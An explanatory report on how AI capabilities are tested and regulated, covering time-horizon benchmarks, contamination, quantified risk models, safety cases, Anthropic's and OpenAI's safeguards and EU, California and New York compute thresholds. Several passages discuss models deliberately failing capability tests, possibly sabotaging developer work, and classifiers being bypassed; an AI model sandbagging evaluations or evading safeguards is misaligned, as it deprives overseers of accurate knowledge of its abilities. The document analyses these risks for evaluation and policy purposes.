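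METR took the same approach with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, basing its conclusion partly on the model's written reasoning and partly on what OpenAI told it about training and elicitation. This is better than relying on scores alone, but it works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer and the developer's statements are accurate and complete.

A small chance of deliberate failure limits what any number of tests can show. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If a model with the ability would fail the test only 5% of the time, a failure reduces the probability to about 1%:

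(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 1.2%

Now suppose that the test would catch every capable model that tries, but there is a 30% chance that a capable model would fail on purpose. A failure then reduces the probability that the model is capable only to 7%. Repeating the test 1,000 times doesn't help if the model would fail on purpose every time. The tester would need other evidence, such as the model's reasoning or its behaviour in tests that it can't tell apart from ordinary use.

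### When tests make models look too capable

Tests can also overstate what a model can do. One cause is contamination, which means that a test's questions or answers are in the model's training data. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, so it could check whether models do better on the public ones. For most models, removing the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%. For Opus 4.6, the horizon fell by 40%.

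Contamination probably did not cause the drop on private tasks, although it could produce a similar pattern. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on the tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Almost all of the difference came from a few public AI research tasks that ask a model to optimise something, and Opus 4.6 is good at such work in general. METR suspects that the result mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a score. The result also shows that a drop on private tasks does not prove contamination.

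A more common problem is that test tasks are tidier than real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while real work often depends on earlier conversations, other people and goals that change along the way. Automatic grading adds to the difference, and METR reports that models do substantially worse when a person judges the whole result than when a program checks it. In another note from March 2026, METR found that project maintainers would not accept many of the AI-written code changes that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark built from faults in real software. Besides whether a change fixes the fault, which a program can check, maintainers have to consider whether other programmers will be able to understand the code and whether it will cause trouble later.

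A METR researcher has argued that it is hard to design a computer-graded test that doesn't overestimate models' real performance. Developers can use the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, so models get a lot of practice at it. To avoid this bias, METR would have to build more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do. Benchmark designers also tend to choose tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two, which could make progress on benchmarks faster than progress on work in general.

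Company data support the suspicion that benchmarks overstate what models can do. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours, compared with about a week on METR's newest tasks. Results also varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model), so a single horizon would describe neither kind of work well.

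But those failures do not show the limit of what a model can do either, since results also depend on how staff set the tasks. Some research tasks may even be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam answers when he defends his comparison.

The same benchmark can overstate how much work a model will do for a typical employee and understate what an expert could get from it with a large budget and months of effort. The employee's results matter more for predicting productivity, and the expert's matter more for ruling out a dangerous ability.

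### Better tests and their costs

Longer tasks are the most direct way to deal with saturation. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased its number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. About three weeks later, METR added Opus 4.6, and the upper end of its interval was about 5.5 times the central estimate.

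Longer tasks are also expensive to time. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would cost at least $800,000, before counting failed attempts or the work of designing the tasks. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs for weeks. Expert estimates of task length are cheaper, but they bring back the errors that METR was trying to remove.

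Larger token budgets reduce the risk of cutting a model off too early, but they are expensive. A week-long task can take billions of tokens, and testers need several attempts to get a reliable success rate. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget beyond which extra tokens no longer help a model complete harder tasks, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. If those predictions work, regulators could learn more from a limited budget, though they would still be relying on estimates for tests that nobody had run.

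Keeping test tasks private reduces contamination, which occurs when tasks end up in a model's training data. To prevent such leaks, METR requires companies that run open models for it to keep no data from its private tasks. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the tasks, and it doesn't stop developers from training on similar ones. A small private set also gives noisy results.

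Human comparison trials measure something closer to real work. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so code that takes longer to fix than to write doesn't count in a model's favor. In METR's trial, early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down. In the follow-up, the people who expected the most from AI were reluctant to take part, which probably made AI's benefit look too small.

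Such trials also take time, and companies may release better models before the results appear. The trials usually measure an average effect, which can hide large gains for a few skilled users. A trial that finds little benefit is therefore weak evidence that nobody can use the model to do harm.

Internal usage data come from real work and can cover far more of it than a trial. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) combines data on how the company's researchers use agents with measures such as code changes and the number of experiments. But employees choose what to delegate. If they give better models harder work, the success rate can stay flat while ability rises. That could explain part of the slow growth Naam found in OpenAI's data, though comparing tasks of the same length removes some of the effect.

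Companies also control what outsiders see. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November assessment, saying the information could speed up other AI developers.

Even an imperfect test can support an upper limit on what a model can do if the model falls far enough short of what a dangerous task requires. Lee puts GPT-4's time horizon at four minutes, while an expert would need 20 hours, or 300 times as long, for The Last Ones. The sevenfold gain that AISI found from a larger token budget would still leave GPT-4 far short. Opus 4.6's time horizon is about 12 hours, so underestimating it by a factor of two would be enough to account for the whole gap.

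## Assessing risk when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

If tests cannot exclude a dangerous ability, developers and officials still have to decide how to treat the model. One approach is to estimate how much harm it might do. The estimate starts from misuse uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with the same person without it. In its simplest form it multiplies three factors:

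expected deaths a year = P(real uplift) × P(someone uses it to cause the harm that year, if the uplift is real) × deaths caused

Suppose, using invented numbers, that if a model gives attackers real uplift, there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses it in an attack that kills a million people. If the chance of real uplift is 0.5%, the expected toll is 0.005 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 50 deaths a year. If the chance is 50%, the toll is 5,000. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from doubt about what the model can do, since the attackers and the weapon are the same in both cases.

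Averaging the two figures does little to help an analyst who can't choose between them. If both are equally likely, the chance of real uplift averages 25.25%, which gives 2,525 expected deaths, about half the higher estimate and 50 times the lower one. The average stays high until evidence makes the higher figure unlikely, and tests of the strongest models seldom provide such evidence.

### Why the worst cases dominate

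Real attacks also vary in how much harm they do. Suppose 90% of attacks kill 10 people, 9% kill 1,000 and 1% kill a million. The average is about 10,100 deaths, and the rarest kind of attack accounts for 99% of it. An analyst who studied 100 past attacks would have a 37% chance of finding none of the deadliest kind. In that case, the analyst would estimate an average of about 100 deaths, roughly a hundredth of the true figure.

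The record of past attacks is an even weaker guide to the risk from a new capability, because past attackers did not have it. If biological attacks have been rare mainly because few people have the skill to carry one out, a model that supplies that skill removes the main reason they are rare.

A period without attacks after a model's release is also weak evidence about whether the model is dangerous. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a model gives real uplift, and a 1% yearly chance of an attack if it does. A year without an attack lowers the 50% estimate only to 49.7%, and ten such years lower it to about 47%. Cyberattacks are much more frequent, so records of ordinary ones can show a change within months, but they are still weak evidence about the rare catastrophic ones.

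### Quantified risk models

Researchers have tried to make such estimates for real threats. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* splits a scenario into parameters and links each one to an indicator of what AI models can do. Experts then give a best guess and a confidence interval for each parameter at several levels of ability, using a procedure meant to reduce overconfidence.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes this approach to cyberattacks and estimates a range for the expected yearly harm worldwide in each scenario. Because suitable experts are scarce, the researchers consulted human experts about AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, and used language models in place of experts for the others. They concede that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, meaning that rare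 catastrophes contribute much of the expected harm, and that modelling the tail separately would probably be more accurate than relying on experts to allow for it.

Intervals widen quickly when an analyst multiplies uncertain factors. Suppose a model has four factors, such as the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, their success rate and the damage per success. If each factor has a 90% interval whose top is ten times its bottom, and the errors are independent and roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the interval for the product spans a factor of 100. If the errors are perfectly correlated, it spans a factor of 10,000. Correlated errors are a concern because the method uses the same group of experts for every parameter, and someone who overrates AI on one parameter may overrate it on all of them.

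These intervals reflect the experts' uncertainty within the model, but not the chance that the model omits an important scenario. Different groups of experts also disagree. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, this makes even the human estimates an uncertain standard for judging those from language models, and it is still unclear whether superforecasters can usefully estimate AI's effect on a single step of a cyberattack.

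Comparisons between options can be more reliable than estimates of total harm. A safeguard that halves attackers' success rate halves the expected harm, however many attackers there are. Officials may also prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds some level. In the opening example, 5,000 expected deaths a year corresponds to a 0.5% yearly chance of a million deaths, which many people would find easier to judge.

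### Safety cases and the inability argument

A developer can also try to show that a model is safe enough without estimating the total harm, by making a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, takes this definition from a British defence standard. Safety cases have a long history in aerospace, nuclear power and the car industry (Feakins, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

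In the simplest safety case for an AI model, called an inability argument, the developer argues that the model could not cause the harm even if someone removed every restriction on it. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the usual steps. People playing the attacker list ways to cause a catastrophe with the unrestricted model. They then design proxy tasks that any model capable of those attacks could also do. The developer trains the model on the proxy tasks and shows that it still fails them.

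Three further assumptions have to hold. The extra training must bring out the model's full ability, the model must not gain the ability later while in use, and the people playing the attacker must be about as inventive as real attackers. If each of the six assumptions independently has a 95% chance of holding, the whole argument has a 74% chance of holding. If any of them fails, the developer has not shown that the model is safe, though it may still be safe.

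In 2024 developers could mostly rely on the argument that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) described this as their primary argument that existing systems could not cause catastrophic harm, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) used it in its sketch of an early safety case. The argument requires models to fail proxy tasks for those capabilities, and newer models often pass. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biological tests that it could run quickly and easily. The company described a "zone of ambiguity" in which it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests alone did not make a strong case that the risk was high.

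Developers then have to argue that people will not be able to use the ability, even if the model has it. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, screen conversations with separate AI systems called classifiers, watch for misuse, and give the riskiest models only to selected customers. These measures lower the chance of use in the risk chain. Safeguards that together stop 99% of attacks would reduce 5,000 expected deaths to 50, the same as the lower estimate, even if no one knows whether the model has the ability.

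*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer might argue that safeguards keep the risk below a specified level. This argument doesn't require proof that the model lacks a dangerous capability, but it is similarly hard to prove that the safeguards can't be bypassed, because testers may miss a way around them. Adding layers of safeguards helps less if the layers share a weakness. Three layers that each stop 90% of attacks will together stop 99.9% if they fail independently, but only 90% if the same attacks get past all three.

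Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months before the company spotted it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's document. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credited the company with revealing mistakes it did not have to reveal. Without that disclosure, an outsider relying on the safeguards would have had no reason to revise their estimate of the risk.

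The argument from safeguards also assumes that the developer keeps control of the model, so it does not cover a stolen copy or a model that anyone can download and modify. For downloadable models, a developer can instead argue that they strengthen society's defences enough to offset the danger. If the model itself might sabotage its developer's work, the developer can restrict what it can access, monitor it and gather evidence about whether it tends to deceive people.

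Feakins wants AI developers to borrow more from the industries that have used safety cases for decades. Those industries' methods could expose missing steps in an argument, but they can't supply a new model with the kind of failure records that aircraft engineers have for their components.

### Safeguards for biological risk in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, before it had established that the model needed them. Its policy set the threshold for these safeguards at the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said the policy required the safeguards for any model that had reached the threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it.

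The evidence was suggestive. In its report on the decision, Anthropic said that Opus 4 performed clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks. It later wrote that, because test results were improving, it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help people who have basic training. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

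Anthropic added classifiers that blocked a narrow range of weapons-related content, and paid outsiders to find ways past them. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to copy to run it elsewhere. One control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time to extract them at that speed, which gives the company a chance to notice.

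OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, which was its threshold for that level. BGR quoted the company's rule that it would not release a model at that level until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risks. Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and sending some of them to experts for review.

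OpenAI had given its reason a month earlier, in a statement quoted in BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears 'High' Capability Threshold in Biology*. The company did not think it was acceptable to wait for a biological incident before deciding which safeguards were enough. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biosecurity, praised the decision to act without definitive evidence.

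Later research did not settle whether Opus 4 had needed its safeguards. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but in February 2026 it still described the evidence as ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished. The company had reserved the right to relax the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. That finding would now matter little, because it would not apply to the newer models. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic committed to maintaining or strengthening the safeguards.

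The decision still looks reasonable, mainly because Anthropic reported that it had been able to adopt the safeguards at reasonable cost, although they sometimes blocked legitimate questions. The company doubted that it could do the same with the stricter measures in its old policy. One standard for securing model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible", according to a RAND report that Anthropic cited.

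### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 but did not put on general sale. It gave the model to a few major technology companies so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything as good. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes this programme as differential access.

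Anthropic's own tests suggested that Claude Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding software flaws and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of those flaws). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* confirmed that the model was a step up from earlier ones, at a time when AI's cyber abilities were already improving quickly. But Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Anthropic therefore knew that the model was better at attacking than its predecessors, but not how much damage it could do.

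The rule behind the decision is less clear than in 2025. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage important work, and automated research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so the company seems to have relied on its judgement of this particular model.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about the two skills. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models write exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

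The gain in finding flaws was harder to measure. Across 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview to secure their software, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the programme came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the rise may partly reflect more searching. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program that people had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages might be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

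Sceptics argued that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview and that its launch had led to no disaster. But some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners, and some of the tests were close to saturated, which hid the difference between the models. The lack of a disaster after GPT-5.5's launch is weak evidence about a model that is better at writing exploits.

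Epoch AI's review supports the decision to restrict access and suggests how long a restriction could help. If the trend continued, models in general would reach Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, with an interval of July 2026 to May 2027. The head start was therefore useful only if defenders used it to fix flaws. A real drawback of the restriction was that companies outside the programme could not use the model for this.

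### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

The decision Anthropic announced in November 2026 concerned AI that speeds up AI research, which could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner. The company's policy gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is that models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice both the rate it would see without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. The second also requires that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and that the trend will likely lead to further acceleration.

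At twice the rate, one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the old rate. If more compute and better algorithms normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the rate makes it 9² = 81 times as effective in the same time.

Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

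That criticism is fair. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 makes training 76 times as effective in a year instead of 81, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. METR's estimates differed by far more than that, so reporting whether the central estimate fell above or below the threshold made the result sound more certain than it was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not.

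On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on its observations of current ones. The day before, it had published its judgement, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR had also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. The statements are compatible, because a company can expect its research to speed up before any one model can do the research alone.

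One good reason to allow a decision based on expectations is that by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research that caused it is already over. Anthropic warned in its October filing that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and admitted in a revised version a week later that this had happened before. A rule that required observed results could have caused the same delay again.

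However, outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected from them, and the material it had kept METR from publishing included its forecasts. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The plans in its policy for this stage include keeping central records of all critical AI development, using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and pursuing ambitious security research. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own. The company was still evaluating the implications when it made the announcement.

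### Where caution should stop

A common objection to restricting a model because a danger cannot be ruled out is that, without a limit, this standard would justify restricting any model, including harmless ones. Someone can always imagine a danger that nobody has tested for, and no number of failed attempts to elicit a dangerous capability reduces the probability that the model has it to zero.

In practice, Anthropic's policy did not require stronger safeguards for every model. The company had decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need them, and it applied them to Opus 4 partly because that model did better on particular tests. The words "sufficiently far below" allowed the company to clear weak models, but they do not specify a distance, so the company could choose the threshold itself.

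A common reply is that the burden of proof should follow the size of the harm. The risk chain makes this more exact. A safeguard is worth its cost if:

P(real uplift) > yearly cost ÷ (yearly chance of use × harm × share of the harm prevented)

Suppose the attack would kill a million people and, if the uplift is real, the yearly chance of use is 1%. A safeguard that prevents 90% of attacks costs $1 billion a year, and the government values each life saved at $10 million. The safeguard is then worth buying if the chance of real uplift is above 1.1%. If the attack would kill 1,000 people, the safeguard's expected benefit would be at most $90 million a year, so it would not be worth buying even if the uplift were certain. Under this approach, the developer has to show that the probability of the danger is below a stated figure, rather than prove that the danger is impossible.

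That may still be hard. In the earlier example, the model's failure on a test lowered the probability of a dangerous ability to 1.2%, slightly above the 1.1% threshold for buying the safeguard. Allowing for the chance that the model failed on purpose left the probability at 7%, so the safeguard would clearly be worth buying.

The reply works less well for the largest harms. If the attack could kill a billion people, the threshold falls to about one in 90,000, and no available test of a strong model could show that the probability is that low. The threshold also depends on the yearly chance of use, which is no better known than the chance of uplift. If the yearly chance of use is 0.1% instead of 1%, the threshold for the million-death attack rises from 1.1% to 11%.

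Counting the harm that caution does removes some of this difficulty. Blocking biological questions can slow medical research, and withholding a model that finds software flaws leaves some of them unfixed. These harms limit how much caution is justified, even when the model could do enormous harm. They also explain why the same doubt can justify a classifier that blocks a narrow range of questions but not a ban on the model.

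The amount of evidence needed also depends on who has to act on it. Anthropic's uncertainty was enough for it to add safeguards to its own models in 2025. But the company said the same uncertainty made a weak case for asking other developers and governments to act, and in its February 2026 policy it no longer promised to match the strictest measures whatever its competitors did.

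## How laws decide which AI systems to regulate

When Anthropic could not rule out a danger, it had to decide only about its own models. Lawmakers have to write rules for companies and models that may not exist yet, and each rule has to specify which systems it covers. They would like to base this on dangerous capability, but nobody can measure that reliably, so they use criteria that are easier to observe, such as training compute, the developer's revenue, what people use a system for, or harm that has already happened.

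Any threshold for regulation will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, and moving it usually reduces one error but increases the other. Suppose 40 models exceed a compute threshold and four of them are dangerous. If a higher threshold covers only eight models, three of them dangerous, the law no longer regulates 31 harmless models but misses one dangerous one. The higher threshold is better only if missing that model does less harm than regulating the 31 harmless ones.

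### The evidence dilemma and the Collingridge dilemma

AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess, which makes it difficult for lawmakers to decide when to act. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* summarises the argument that governments can't always wait for perfect evidence, but that acting without enough of it carries its own risks.

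David Collingridge, a British scholar, described an older version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

AI makes both halves of Collingridge's dilemma worse. Regulators can lose control of a model in a day, because a developer that lets people download it cannot recall the copies. They also learn less by waiting than they do with cars or chemicals, since companies often replace a model before anyone has finished studying it.

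### The laws in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for particular uses. The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online text of the law as of 27 July 2026, puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

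The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher. It applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting the revenue of affiliated companies, have extra duties. New York's RAISE Act now has the same two thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

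| Law | Models or developers covered | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
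| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The federal government has tried to override such state laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Congress or the courts would probably have to act to override one permanently.

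In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

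Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but saw no quick path to a law. The Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Their win makes Congress less likely to pass a law written mainly to block state rules, but not less likely to replace those rules with a stricter national standard.

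### Training compute

For a typical language model, a developer can estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable values. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

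6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

This is 20% above the EU's threshold and about an eighth of California's. If only some of a model's parameters are active for each token, the formula uses the active ones.

Lawmakers like this measure because a company can tell before training whether the law will apply. The answer also doesn't depend on a test that a model might fail on purpose.

Outsiders can make a rough check if they know what hardware the developer used. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 35 days, also perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. But if an outsider knows only that the chips ran at between 30% and 50% of their maximum speed, the total could be from 0.9 to 1.5 × 10²⁵, a range that includes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Such errors matter little for a model that used 50 times as much computation, because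 it would be over the threshold either way.

Compute is a weaker guide to what the finished model can do, because reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability for relatively little compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 150 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations. It then has the model write a trillion tokens of practice answers and trains it on them. Writing takes two operations per parameter for each token and training takes six, so this adds 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations and brings the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵. Both SB 53 and the AI Act count later training of this kind, so the model crosses the EU's threshold, though the developer's records may be the only evidence that it did.

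Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, is harder to handle. If a model with 30 billion parameters trains on 5 trillion tokens generated by the 200-billion-parameter model, its training takes 9 × 10²³ operations. Generating the tokens takes another 2 × 10²⁴. The total is less than a third of the EU's threshold, although the small model may be able to do much of what the larger one can. Adding the larger model's training would put the total over the threshold, so whether the small model crosses it depends on how much of the earlier computation is counted.

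The Commission has dealt with part of this problem. The Technology's Legal Edge article *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a smaller variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from did. The variant therefore falls under the Act's basic duties, but the test for systemic risk is separate and stricter.

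A compute threshold also doesn't account for what happens after training. AISI found in its cybersecurity tests that giving a model more computing time to work on a task can increase its time horizon several times over. That extra computing time doesn't count as training compute.

Both kinds of error have real examples. GPT-4 is above the EU's line because it took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, by outside estimates. Its time horizon is about four minutes, and by the standards of late 2026 it poses little danger. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's line. DeepSeek used it to build R1, which anyone could download and which roughly matched one of OpenAI's best models in mathematics and coding. Nobody showed that R1 was dangerous, but if a model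 at that level had a dangerous ability, the presumption would not have covered it.

Both errors grow as the technology improves. Cheaper chips push more ordinary models over the threshold, while better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a result that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 takes about 4 × 10²³ in 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that companies would soon have tens of models above the EU's threshold, which reflects the technology of 2023. Raising the threshold would exempt many harmless models, but it would still miss efficient models that are already below it.

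### Capability

The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk, but the company can try to show that it doesn't. Under Article 52, as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Commission must reject the company's arguments if they aren't supported well enough. The company therefore has to prove that its model poses no systemic risk, which tests can seldom do for a strong model.

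The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. The European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists the criteria it must consider, including the model's size, training data, compute, benchmark results and number of users. If the developer's compute figure is missing, officials can use estimates of training cost, time or energy. Designation is the obvious way to cover a model like R1, but most of the criteria, like the compute threshold, are substitutes for capability.

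The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. This keeps the definition up to date without new legislation, but a model can fall behind the most advanced ones and still be dangerous. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2028.

Work on the Commission's criteria for systemic risk seems to have been slow. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but postponed work on the criteria.

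Lawmakers leave most capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions to developers. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, has companies define risk tiers by what their models can do. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they define and assess their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

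Letting developers set their own thresholds has some advantages, because they know their models best and can revise a threshold quickly. But it also lets a company decide how cautious it has to be. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise little or to use vague terms. If it weakens the framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need the state's permission.

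A capability threshold can also misclassify models. A harmless model can score above it because test questions were in its training data, and a dangerous model can score below it by deliberately failing the test.

### Company size and spending

Revenue is much easier to check than capability, because accountants already audit it. A revenue threshold also spares small companies and universities paperwork that a large developer can easily handle. Legislators raised SB 53's threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns (California Assembly, 2025).

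New York first tried a different measure. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold exempts more capable models. If prices fall by 30% a year, a $100 million training run costs $49 million two years later for an equally capable model. Developers can also dispute which experiments and failed runs count toward the cost.

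Neither revenue nor spending measures danger. A phone company with large sales would need a full safety framework if it trained a mediocre assistant using more than 10²⁶ operations, while a small company with a much better model might not. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, an AI start-up, at $32 billion in 2025, before it had released a product. If a company like that trained a powerful model and used it only internally, SB 53 would require neither a safety framework nor a public report on the model. The company would have to report critical safety incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

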